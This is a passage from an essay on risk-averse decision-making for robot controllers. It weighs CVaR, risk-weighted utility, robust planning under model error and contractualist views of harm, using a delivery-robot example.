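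Pettigrew's other challenge is that risk-weighted values are worse estimates of what bets will pay. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a coin lands heads, another pays 100 if it lands tails, and a third pays 50 regardless. Expected utility values all three at 50, while p² values them at 25, 25 and 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for p². Buchak answers that the larger error makes one set of estimates worse than another, but does not lead anyone to choose an option that is worse in every case. A designer can also avoid the problem by reporting expected harm as the forecast and using r only to rank policies.

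Thoma and Weisberg raise a difficulty that matters more for controllers. Even gamble A is risky, because money is not valuable in itself and a life with an extra million can still go well or badly. They replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, using a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where the million adds 1. Under p², B now beats A by 0.900 to 0.887, and the Allais pattern disappears. Narrower curves restore it, but only if they are so narrow that people are almost certain life with the million will turn out better than they would have expected without it.

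Buchak replies that money mainly makes very bad lives rarer, so the curves should be lopsided. Some lopsided curves restore the pattern, though she admits that these figures are speculative. She also argues that people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value, and that their reasoning is sound for the simple problem they have in mind.

A robot's designer cannot assume in the same way that an episode's cost is the harm it actually causes, because that cost may be an average over different outcomes. Suppose a cost of 14 in the low-variance policy stands for a near miss that causes no harm nine times in ten and 140 units of harm otherwise. The mean is still 10, but 5% of episodes now cause 140 units of harm, and CVaR 0.1 rises from 14 to 73. A risk-averse designer therefore has to know the spread of harm behind each cost, whereas a designer who judges by expected harm needs only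 the average.

### Changing course on arrival

The main objection to pure risk aversion, which builds on the reversal caused by the robot's idle days, is that a controller can make a plan and then abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of reaching a hazard, and the rest of its route is harmless. At the hazard it can accept 50 units of harm, or take a gamble with a 40% chance of 100 units and a 60% chance of none.

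Before the robot sets out, the plan to gamble leads to a loss of 100 in 4% of episodes. The worst 10% of episodes are that 4% and another 6% with no loss, so the plan's CVaR 0.1 is 40. This looks better than the plan to accept a loss of 50, which has a CVaR 0.1 of 50. Once the robot arrives, accepting the loss looks better, because the worst 10% of the gamble's remaining possible outcomes all have a loss of 100, which raises its CVaR 0.1 to 100.

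The same reversal happens under p² weighting, so it is not specific to CVaR. If utility is minus cost, the gamble is better beforehand (−7.84 against −9.5 for the sure option) but worse on arrival (−64 against −50). The gamble has the lower expected harm both times. As in the Allais choices, a risk-averse chooser finds a sure thing much less attractive when it is only one branch of a larger gamble.

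Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that preferences like these can lead people to a strategy that is worse than an available alternative however things turn out. In the hazard example, suppose the designer foresees that the robot will accept the harm of 50, and can disable that option in advance by adding 5 units of harm to every episode. Disabling it lowers CVaR 0.1 from 50 to 45, so the designer does so. But a robot that kept the option and gambled anyway would do 5 fewer units of harm in every possible case.

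One remedy is to stick to the original plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. The robot gambles at the hazard because that was the best plan at the start, so nobody has to spend resources on constraining it in advance. But it gambles only because 90% of its trips would have avoided the hazard, which does not make the gamble any safer for someone standing next to it. Majumdar and Pavone think a robot's best decision should not depend on scenarios that it knows can no longer occur, and this robot's decision does.

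Buchak defends planning ahead in her reply to Joyce. Joyce's example is Jacob, whose risk function is p² and who values money in proportion to its amount. A bookmaker offers him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays a dollar with a probability of 0.3. Jacob would pay at most 9 cents. A second bookmaker offers him 50 cents to take the other side of the same bet, but he would want at least 51. If he judges each offer alone, he refuses both and misses a certain profit of 40 cents. Buchak replies that he should compare whole plans, see that accepting both offers is best, and carry out that plan.

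The reply works for Jacob because once he owns the first bet, the second offer cancels his risk and he gladly accepts it. But when the robot reaches the hazard, its ranking no longer favors the plan, so it needs resolve as well as foresight. Buchak has claimed that either foresight or resolve can keep a risk-averse person consistent over time. Briggs disputes the claim about foresight, and the example of the designer who pays 5 to disable an option seems to support Briggs.

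Majumdar and Pavone prefer to reapply the risk measure at every step, working backwards from the end. At the hazard, the CVaR 0.1 is 100 for the gamble and 50 for accepting the cost. One step earlier, the robot has a 10% chance of reaching the hazard, so the values are again 100 and 50. The robot therefore plans to accept the cost, and does so when it reaches the hazard.

With this approach, the score no longer has a plain meaning. The gamble's score at the start is 100, but the mean of the worst 10% of episodes is 40. In other tasks the score understates that mean. If a robot has a 1% chance at each of ten steps of a fault that causes 100 units of harm and ends the episode, the step-by-step score is about 65, while the mean of the worst 10% of episodes is about 96. A regulator who set a limit of 70 on the step-by-step score would allow a much worse tail than that figure suggests. Majumdar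 and Pavone acknowledge that their measure is harder to interpret and leave open whether anyone can avoid this.

A designer can instead add the cost so far, or the spent budget, to the state that the controller observes. This uses a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev's work on portfolios:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-t,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

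The designer fixes the threshold t before the episode, and the controller then minimises the average amount by which total cost exceeds t. This requires keeping track of the cost so far. In the hazard case the best threshold is 0. The average excess is then 40 for the gamble and 50 for the alternative, so the controller gambles, as planned.

The controller is now consistent, but only because it is no longer risk-averse in Buchak's sense. With t fixed, it minimises the expected value of a function that is zero for harm up to t and rises by the same amount with each further unit. If t is 20, a robot that has already caused 15 units of harm gives no weight to the next 5, and a robot that has passed 20 is risk-neutral for the rest of the episode. Two robots in the same place, with the same people around them, may act differently because of the harm each caused earlier. The learner also has more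 states to explore.

### Taking risks for other people

Buchak's theory permits risk aversion without requiring it, so a designer who accepts it could still choose the high-variance policy. Her argument in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* goes further for choices that affect others. In her example, you are choosing between heat and ice for an acquaintance's hurt shoulder, and he is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself. If you don't know which risks he would take, Buchak thinks you should choose ice.

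She generalises this into a principle: when you choose for someone else, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. With tastes, by contrast, you may guess, as when you buy someone ice cream without knowing which flavour they like.

Her reason is that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than people who end up fairly well off. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor answer to someone in intense pain, while "it might have been a pulled muscle" is a decent answer to someone whose moderate pain has not improved. But the person with the spasm is owed some answer too, so the worst case is not the only one that matters under this principle. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, heat would be the right choice.

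A robot's designer rarely knows how the people around it feel about risk, so Buchak's default would apply. Whether that default selects the low-variance policy depends on how much caution is reasonable, and Buchak concedes that nobody can specify the limit precisely. An exponent of 2.4 may well be too cautious. A weight of 12% on the worst tenth of episodes is much easier to defend, and with that weight the default favours the low-variance policy when expected harm is equal.

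People who allow for different attitudes to risk disagree about which attitude to use when choosing for others. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out three possibilities: the chooser may use any rational attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the people affected. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, find a similar division for AI systems that act with little supervision. If such a system is a proxy for its user, it should copy the user's attitude to risk. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, its developers should set that attitude or tightly restrict it. A delivery robot is closer to a tool, and most of the people it could injure are not its users.

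Buchak also extends her principle from one person's possible fates to the actual fates of many people. She imagines people choosing a social arrangement without knowing who they will be, assigns them all the cautious default, and concludes that the interests of the worse off should count for more. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that, when outcomes are uncertain, her method can recommend choices that go against everyone's rational preferences or guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, questions her assumption that people should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone.

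In the shoulder case, the acquaintance whom the heat might hurt is also the one it might help, but many robots' tasks put some people at risk to benefit others. If he had been known to like such gambles, you could tell him afterwards that the risk was worth it to him. A delivery robot mostly benefits its owner and customers, so its designer usually can't say that to a pedestrian it has hit.

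## The case for caution when the model may be wrong

The two policies do equal harm on average only if the designer has the probabilities right. The high-variance policy's mean cost is 100p, where p is the share of its episodes that are severe. At the assumed rate of 10%, the mean is 10, but it exceeds the budget if the true rate is above 25%. Errors in the low-variance policy's probabilities matter much less, because its mean cost stays between 6 and 14 however often each outcome occurs, which is always within the budget. If more than 14% of the high-variance policy's episodes are severe, it does more harm on average than the low-variance policy could at any probabilities of those two outcomes.

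A designer who is risk-neutral about a fair die can therefore still prefer the low-variance policy if they have a reason to distrust the 10% figure. They don't have to treat large harms as disproportionately bad or give bad outcomes extra weight.

### How far to trust an estimated failure rate

Uncertainty about the model doesn't by itself give a strictly risk-neutral designer a reason for caution. The true rate could be below 10% as well as above it. If the designer's beliefs about the rate average 10%, the expected harm is 10, whether the range of possible rates is narrow or wide. For this designer, model error counts against the high-variance policy only if the estimate tends to be too low.

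Training is likely to select a policy that looks safer than it is, because the learner searches through many policies for the one that looks best. Suppose ten policies each have a severe episode 30% of the time, which puts all of them over budget. The learner tests each policy for 20 episodes and accepts it if at most five are severe, which happens 42% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten looks acceptable is above 99%, and the learner will then choose a policy that is over budget. Chance distorts the estimates less when costs vary little. After 20 episodes, the standard error of the estimated mean cost is 6.7 for the high-variance policy and 0.9 for the low-variance one.

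Rare failures are harder still to estimate, because most tests contain none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

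A rate of one severe episode in ten would be far too high for a real delivery robot. Suppose instead that one occurs in 10,000 deliveries and costs 100,000, so the mean cost is again 10. The company runs 1,000 test deliveries and sees no severe episode. If its estimate of one in 10,000 is right, the chance of seeing none is 90%. But the chance would still be 61% if the true rate were five in 10,000, and the mean cost would then be 50, twice the budget. The upper bound on the rate after these tests is three in 1,000, so the mean cost could be as high as 300.

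The company needs 12,000 deliveries without a severe episode to bring that figure down to the budget of 25, and 30,000 to confirm the assumed rate of one in 10,000. A single robot making 20 deliveries a day would take about four years to complete 30,000. A robot twice as safe as assumed would have only a 22% chance of completing them without a severe episode. The calculation also assumes that the test streets resemble the streets where the robots will work and that nobody changes the software in the meantime.

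### Two risk measures as worst cases

A designer who distrusts the assumed model can consider the expected cost under the worst model that seems possible. Two ways of choosing the set of possible models lead to familiar risk measures.

One is to let the true probability of any outcome be up to 1/α times the assumed one. As Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, explain, the worst expected cost is then exactly CVaR:

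$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi}\ \sum_i \xi_i\,p_i\,c_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \sum_i \xi_i\,p_i = 1$$

Here pᵢ is the assumed probability of outcome i, cᵢ is its cost, and ξᵢ is the factor by which that probability is wrong. An opponent who wants to maximize the expected cost would raise the probabilities of the highest-cost outcomes to the limit and take that probability from the lowest-cost ones. This leaves only the worst share α of episodes, each weighted by 1/α, and their average cost is CVaR.

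When α is 0.1, the opponent can multiply probabilities by ten. This raises the high-variance policy's rate of severe episodes from 10% to 100%, for a mean cost of 100. Under the low-variance policy, the opponent can at most make every episode cost 14. When α is 0.4, the factor is 2.5, which raises the high-variance policy's severe rate to 25% and its mean cost to exactly 25. Applying the budget to the worst 40% of episodes is therefore the same as allowing for a failure rate 2.5 times the estimate.

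Majumdar and Pavone describe a more general result. Every risk measure that meets the first four of their axioms equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions. The same limit on CVaR can thus express pure risk aversion or distrust of the model. The difference is in how the designer should set α. Someone who is risk-averse for its own sake can keep α at 0.1 even when the probabilities are certain, while someone who worries about model error should relax it as evidence accumulates. Suppose that three designers all estimate a severe rate of 10%, from different numbers of tests:

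| Test episodes | Severe episodes | 95% upper bound on the rate | Mean cost at that bound | Matching α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 39% | 39 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 3 | 24% | 24 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 10 | 16% | 16 | 0.61 |

The high-variance policy fails the budget after ten tests and passes after 30, although the estimate is the same. By this reasoning, a limit on CVaR 0.1 is much too strict for a policy that has been tested 100 times, because the limit guards against a severe rate of 100%.

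The other approach lets the opponent choose any probabilities for the known outcomes, but charges for moving away from the assumed ones. *InFlow* (2026), which plans the seasonal storage of energy, uses the standard formula:

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta C}\big] = \max_{Q}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}, \qquad D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

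P is the assumed model and Q is the opponent's. D is their relative entropy, which measures how far apart the two models are and is zero when they agree. The left-hand side is the exponential, or *entropic*, risk measure. A larger θ reduces the penalty for departing from P, so the designer guards against larger model errors. The opponent's best reply multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to e^(θc), which is largest for the outcomes with the highest cost.

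With θ = 0.02, the opponent raises the high-variance policy's severe rate from 10% to 45%. This raises the expected cost to 45.1, and subtracting the charge of 20.4 leaves a score of 24.7. Under the low-variance policy, the opponent gains little by moving probability from 6 to 14, so its best choice is to raise the probability of 14 from 50% to only 54%, for a score of 10.2. If a unit of harm cancels a unit of return, the low-variance policy nets 79.8 and the high-variance policy nets 75.3. The low-variance policy stays ahead for any θ above about 0.015.

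These results depend on penalizing distance from the reference model. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) points out that the exponential measure no longer applies if the designer sets a maximum distance instead. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) covers both cases by showing that every convex risk measure is a worst-case expectation with some penalty for leaving the reference model. For CVaR, the penalty is zero if no probability increases by more than a factor of 1/α, and infinite otherwise. AI alignment researchers also use the exponential version. *DARC* (2026) applies it to rewards, where an opponent lowers the expected reward subject to a penalty for distance.

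When the exponential penalty is used to guard against model error, every unit of harm counts the same under each model. This avoids the absurdity of using it to describe harm, where it can make one more bruise thousands of times as bad as the first. But the size of the error it guards against still depends on the size of the harm. If a severe episode causes 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the high-variance policy's score at θ = 0.02 rises from 24.7 to 885, because the extra harm outweighs the opponent's penalty for choosing a severe rate of almost 100%. A designer who thinks the 10% severe rate might be wrong by a factor of 2.5 has no reason to fear a larger error just because the accident is worse. CVaR 0.4 keeps the factor at 2.5 and gives a score of 250.

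### From risk-sensitive control to robust planning

Engineers first used the exponential measure to express an attitude to risk. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits Howard and Matheson (1972) with the first study of risk-sensitive Markov decision processes. In 1973 Jacobson solved the problem for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, and related the solution to a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbances. Chapman (2022), in *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems*, lists Glover and Doyle (1988) as the next to link this approach with robustness. They connected Jacobson's kind of controller with H-infinity control, which limits how much a system can amplify even the worst disturbance.

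The exponential measure is also easy to compute. Because e^(θ(a+b)) is e^(θa) times e^(θb), the harm so far multiplies every option's score by the same factor and can't change which option is best. The controller can therefore choose using only its present state, and it has no reason to abandon a plan halfway. With θ = 0.02, the robot in the hazard example plans to accept 50 units of harm and still chooses to when it arrives. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, report that the calculation for a simulated stormwater system took 10 minutes with the exponential measure and 136 hours with CVaR, though they had not optimised their code for speed.

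The meaning of θ is less clear. When θ is small, the measure is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, and *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) still describes θ as setting the trade-off between them. At θ = 0.02, the approximation is excellent for the low-variance policy, but for the high-variance policy it gives 19 instead of 24.7. Chapman describes a simulated thermostat for which a more risk-averse setting sometimes increased both the mean and the variance of the cost. That would be strange if the setting were meant to trade one for the other, but it is easier to understand if the controller is designed for a worse model than the one in the simulation.

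In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, built the uncertainty into the planning problem itself. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the single model of the task with a set of models 𝓜, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}^{M}_{\pi}[R]$$

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an action leads to one state with probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to another with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the first state is the good one, its worst-case probability is 0.6, because the other state's probability is at most 0.4.

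Planners usually assume that the opponent can choose the worst probabilities separately for every state and action, an assumption called *rectangularity*. This lets them solve the problem one step at a time, but it also allows the worst case to occur at every step together. In the hazard example, an opponent who can raise probabilities by up to a factor of ten at each step can make the robot certain both to reach the hazard and to cause harm there. The expected harm is then 100, the same score as in Majumdar and Pavone's step-by-step method. This requires turning a 4% chance into a certainty, an error of a factor of 25.

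Chow and colleagues instead give the opponent one allowance for the whole episode. The product of the factors along any path must not exceed 1/α. They prove that the worst expected cost under this condition is the CVaR of the total cost. In the hazard example, a total factor of ten raises the chance of harm from 4% to 40%, so the score is 40. The allowance limits how many things can go wrong in one episode, whereas the step-by-step opponent gets a new allowance at each state.

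They also tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that had to cross a map with 80 obstacles. They computed two policies on this map, one to minimise expected cost and the other to minimise CVaR at level 0.11. Then they moved each obstacle to a neighbouring square with probability one half and ran each policy 400 times. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 runs and the CVaR policy in five. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was only 4% higher.

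This is good evidence that a CVaR policy can withstand a faulty map, at least in a simple simulation. The theorem doesn't fully explain this result, because it covers wrong probabilities for known outcomes, and a moved obstacle can cause a collision that wasn't a possible outcome on the original map. The test also doesn't show that risk aversion was necessary, since a risk-neutral planner given the true rate at which obstacles move would probably have kept its distance too.

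In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) treats robust planning as a two-player game and describes its links with risk-averse planning.

### What difference ignorance makes

Suppose one designer knows that severe harm occurs in 10% of episodes, while another thinks the rate is either 0% or 20%, with equal probability. For a single episode, both face a 10% chance of a loss of 100. The mean, variance and CVaR 0.1 are the same for both, so a risk measure that depends only on this distribution can't distinguish a known rate from an uncertain one.

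Unlike the first designer, the second can run tests to find out the rate of severe episodes. If the rate is 20%, the chance of seeing no severe episode in 20 tests is about 1%. Suppose a unit of harm is as bad as losing two units of return. Before any tests, both designers value the high-variance policy at 80 and the low-variance policy at 70. After the tests, the second designer can run the high-variance policy if the rate is 0%, when it is worth 100, and otherwise switch to the low-variance policy, which is worth 70. The average is about 85, a gain of about 5 units per later episode. Not knowing the rate therefore gives a risk-neutral designer a reason to test before choosing, but no reason to prefer the low-variance policy when testing is impossible.

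Many people avoid bets with unknown odds simply because the odds are unknown. The economist Daniel Ellsberg imagined one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 balls in an unknown mix of both. People often prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No probability of drawing red from the second urn fits this pattern, because red and black would each have to be less likely than one half, yet their probabilities must add up to one. Majumdar and Pavone note that expected utility theory doesn't account for this aversion, and that newer theories represent it as minimising a worst case over several probability distributions.

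Someone who judges policies by expected harm can reject this preference for much the same reasons as pure risk aversion. Interpreting CVaR as a guard against model error doesn't remove its inconsistencies either. When the robot worked only one day in ten, including the idle days reversed the ranking by CVaR 0.1. Under the new interpretation, this happens because, with the low-variance policy, the opponent uses the whole factor of ten to turn every day into a working day, even though the designer may know the timetable exactly.

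Estimating chance and ignorance separately solves this particular problem. The designer treats the timetable as known and allows a factor of ten only for the uncertain severe rate. That rate was 8% in the example, so it could be as high as 80%. The high-variance policy's worst-case mean is then 80 on a working day and 8 averaged over all days. For the low-variance policy the figures are 14 and 1.4, so the idle days no longer affect the ranking.

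Badings and colleagues give a reason to describe ignorance with a range instead of probabilities. In their view, an engineer who knows only that a car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg has no logical justification for assigning probabilities to the values in that range.

A designer who has probabilities for the possible models may not need to plan for the worst case. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) describes a robot that can sprint or crawl across a bridge. Sprinting earns 100 if conditions are good and loses 1,000 if they are bad, while crawling is safe but earns less than a successful sprint. The paper's method adds more caution the less the robot knows, and it makes the robot crawl until it is about 98.3% sure that conditions are good. But here the added caution lowers the value of both actions by the same amount, so ordinary expected value gives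 the same threshold. The threshold is high because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

### Choosing which errors to fear

Sometimes the evidence for the low-variance policy is weaker than the evidence for the high-variance one. Suppose a company has records of 100,000 episodes under the high-variance policy, 10% of them severe. It knows the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, so the mean cost is almost certainly between 9.8 and 10.2. It has tried a new low-variance policy only ten times and seen costs of 6 and 14. Ten trials without a severe episode can't rule out a cost of 100 in up to 26% of episodes, which would bring the mean to about 33. A designer who takes model error seriously should prefer the high-variance policy or test the new one further. It would take at least seven more trials, all without a severe episode, to bring the bound within the budget.

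At realistic failure rates, a few more tests won't be enough to rule out severe harm. After 1,000 clean deliveries, the 3/n bound on the probability of a catastrophe costing 100,000 is the same for any policy, however narrow its spread of recorded costs. The low-variance policy is safer only if the designer has some other reason to rule out severe harm. For example, the weight and motor of a light robot that cannot exceed walking pace limit the damage it can do, and the designer can check both without waiting for an accident.

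CVaR gives no reason for caution about a catastrophe to which the model assigns zero probability, because it can only multiply that probability, and any multiple of zero is zero. Relative entropy has the same limitation. When Ganguly and Křetínský raised the loss from a supposedly impossible disaster from 50 to 1,000, a risk measure based on relative entropy did not change. They propose measuring distance by how much probability the opponent moves and how far. This makes unmodelled disasters possible but penalised, and under their measure the same change raised the estimated risk by 807.5.

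This choice of distance can remove the case against the high-variance policy. Suppose that costs of up to 100 are possible under either policy and that the designer measures distance in units of cost. Moving 1% of episodes from a cost of 0 to 100 then uses one unit of the opponent's allowance and adds one to the mean. Any other shift towards higher costs also raises the mean by the amount of allowance it uses. With an allowance of 15, the opponent can raise the mean cost of either policy from 10 to 25, so the low-variance policy is no safer. It has an advantage only if the designer trusts the claim that it cannot cause severe harm more than the claim that the high-variance policy rarely does.

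If the designer is too cautious, the system may stop working. Majumdar and Pavone write that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". In Ganguly and Křetínský's example, a drone in a canyon always assumes the worst possible wind, so it keeps hovering after the air has calmed, until its operators switch it off. Wang and Chapman consider worst-case planning suitable when engineers can state the limits of the disturbances with enough certainty, those limits don't change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy isn't too cautious to use. They say it has been very successful in aerospace.

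Ganguly and Křetínský shrink the set of models the robot guards against as it learns. In a simulated corridor that might be stormy, caution reduced the robot's value by 8.4 units when it assigned calm and storm equal probability. The loss fell to 4.4 when it was 95% sure of calm, and to zero when it was certain. But the robot's uncertainty covers only the conditions its designers listed. If the real conditions aren't on the list, it can still become confident in one that is and lose its caution while its model is wrong.

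## The case from the person who is harmed

Even if testing has settled the probabilities of harm under both policies, and every unit of harm counts the same, someone can still object to the high-variance policy on behalf of the people it injures. Imagine 1,000 deliveries, each past a different pedestrian. Under the high-variance policy, about 100 pedestrians suffer 100 units of harm each and the other 900 suffer none. Under the low-variance policy, each of the 1,000 suffers either 6 or 14 units. The total is about 10,000 units in both cases.

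C. S. Lewis thought that adding up different people's pain gives a total that nobody feels. In a passage quoted in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), he points out that if two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, nobody in the room suffers 2x. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) illustrates the same idea with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is lying in a television transmitter room, getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. Steuwer thinks they clearly should free him, however great the viewers' total annoyance.

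The example gives the low-variance policy only limited support. Missing part of a football match is trivial compared with electric shocks, but 14 units of harm is a seventh of 100. Some philosophers accept *limited aggregation*, the view that many smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one if each is serious enough to compare with it. They could add up the harms of the low-variance policy and find the two policies equal.

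### Complaints before and after the outcome

*Contractualism* is the view that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person. In Scanlon's version, the action must follow from a principle nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million people with headaches cannot combine their complaints to outweigh that of one person who would otherwise die. The right option is usually the one that keeps the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible.

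When nobody knows the outcome yet, contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint is. *Ex ante* contractualists judge people's prospects beforehand, so a one-in-ten chance of 100 units of harm gives a complaint of 10. *Ex post* contractualists look at what each person will end up suffering. If somebody will foreseeably suffer 100 units, that person's complaint is 100, even if nobody can say who it will be. If all 1,000 pedestrians face the same risk, their strongest complaints are:

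| Policy | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Low-variance | 10 | 14 |
| High-variance, severe in 10% of episodes | 10 | 100 |
| High-variance, severe in 8% | 8 | 100 |
| High-variance, severe in 20% | 20 | 100 |

The ex ante figures are the mean costs. When the policies have the same mean cost, no pedestrian has a reason to prefer the low-variance one, and the people who would lose 10 units of return have a reason to oppose it. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, sees this as a general difficulty for the ex ante form, because it is unclear how its recommendations differ from those of ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

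An ex post contractualist prefers the low-variance policy in every row, including the one where it does more total harm. They would still prefer it even if the high-variance policy severely hurt exactly one pedestrian in 1,000 and did not harm the others, for a total harm of 100 instead of 10,000. A designer who ranked policies by CVaR 0.1 would switch to the high-variance policy long before its total harm fell that low.

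### What each person would choose alone

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante form. In the example Rüger takes from Frick, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

Frick begins with a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, life with a paralysed leg might be worth 8, while the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to Ann on average. Anyone who cared only about her would therefore choose the risky vaccine. The same is true of every other child. Since the children's interests never conflict, Frick concludes that all of them should get the risky vaccine, even though about 1,000 will die. The doctor can tell each family: "When we had to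 choose, we did what was in your own best interest."

Ex post contractualists would give every child the vaccine that paralyses a leg, because somebody would almost certainly die if every child got the other one, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Scanlon took the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

Frick's argument would also justify the high-variance policy if every pedestrian were a customer and received the return from one delivery. Each could then expect 100 − 10 = 90 units from the high-variance policy and 90 − 10 = 80 from the low-variance one. The argument is weaker for a pedestrian who gets none of the return, because the company cannot say that it acted in that person's interest.

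Sophia Reibetanz defends the ex post form by arguing that if we know a principle will affect someone in a certain way, that person's complaint should reflect the full harm, whether or not we can identify them. Otsuka's *Risking life and limb* (2015) discusses how to discount harms by their improbability. In one of Otsuka's cases, as Steuwer recounts it, a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen. The government can stop it in a way that causes Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose a leg. Or it can release a dust cloud over California that will kill exactly one of 40 million people, someone with an unknown genetic predisposition.

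It seems right to take Bob's leg to save a life. But if each Californian can complain only about a one-in-40-million risk, Bob's complaint about losing a leg is the strongest, so the government has to release the dust. Otsuka explains that taking the leg seems right because a real person is going to die, even though we don't know who. He reaches the same verdict when a giant roulette wheel picks the victim at random.

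### A small risk for 40 million people

Steuwer tests both forms on a case in which a pollutant will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical can neutralise it, but gives each of the state's 40 million residents an independent one-in-40-million chance of dying. Suppose death reduces a person's well-being by 10 units and losing the finger reduces it by 0.2.

For each resident, releasing the chemical has an expected cost of 10/40,000,000, or 0.00000025, which is far lower than that of losing a finger. An ex ante contractualist would therefore release it. An ex post contractualist considers the 63% chance that at least one person dies. Steuwer proposes that the ex post view should discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that nobody dies, which reduces it from 10 to 6.3. That is still over 30 times the complaint about a finger, so on this view the state may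 not release the chemical, and forty million people each lose a finger to prevent one expected death.

The result changes if each county decides for itself. Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, and the chance that at least one of them dies is 1.1%. The strongest complaint is about 0.11, less than the 0.2 for a lost finger, so the county may release the chemical. If every local authority is that small, they can all release it, and everyone in California gets the treatment that the state had to refuse. Steuwer calls this absurd, because nobody's risk has changed.

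Delivery robots would raise the same problem. Suppose that the high-variance policy severely injures a pedestrian once in 10,000 deliveries, and that the victim has a complaint of 100. A town that expects 100 deliveries has a 1% chance of a severe injury, so the discounted complaint is 1, well below the 14 under the low-variance policy. A country that expects a million deliveries is practically certain to have a victim, so the complaint stays at about 100. Each town could therefore approve a policy that the national regulator would have to ban.

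A defender of the ex post form can answer that contractualists judge general principles, not single decisions. A principle that lets one county release the chemical lets every county release it, so the county should reason as the state does. This reply removes the inconsistency, but it makes the ex post form very strict, because almost any common activity will kill someone if enough people do it for long enough.

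### Whether ordinary life survives

Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists would rule out all action if they judged everyday risky conduct by principles that do not add up harms across people. Air travel is the usual example. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and cannot enjoy the benefits of flying. Each has a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of being severely injured by falling debris, so about ten of them will be. For an ex post contractualist, an injury such as losing an arm is worse than anything a passenger loses by staying at home, so the flights must stop.

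Endörfer replies that a remote risk counts in full only if it is foreseeable that someone will suffer the harm, meaning that the chance of at least one victim is close to one. Much private behaviour falls below that threshold, but an airline's does not. Endörfer also argues that when the harms on each side are equally serious, the number of people harmed can decide between them. Letting ambulances ignore traffic rules is then justifiable, even on the ex post view, if it kills one person but saves two who would otherwise have died. Finally, a fully compensated victim may be left with a smaller burden than a passenger who loses air travel.

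This leaves practices that kill some people for the much smaller benefit of others. Endörfer accepts that these must be forbidden without some special justification, so perhaps we should not route flights over residential areas or set speed limits that are almost certain to kill people. Fried's claim is therefore too strong, but an ex post contractualist would still have to forbid much of modern transport.

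Rüger mentions softening the view by letting a very large loss of overall well-being override the strongest complaint. He has misgivings, because a theory that relies on other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer may not be worth much. The change would also make the choice between the two policies depend partly on total harm, which the ex post contractualist had hoped to avoid.

### Known and unknown victims

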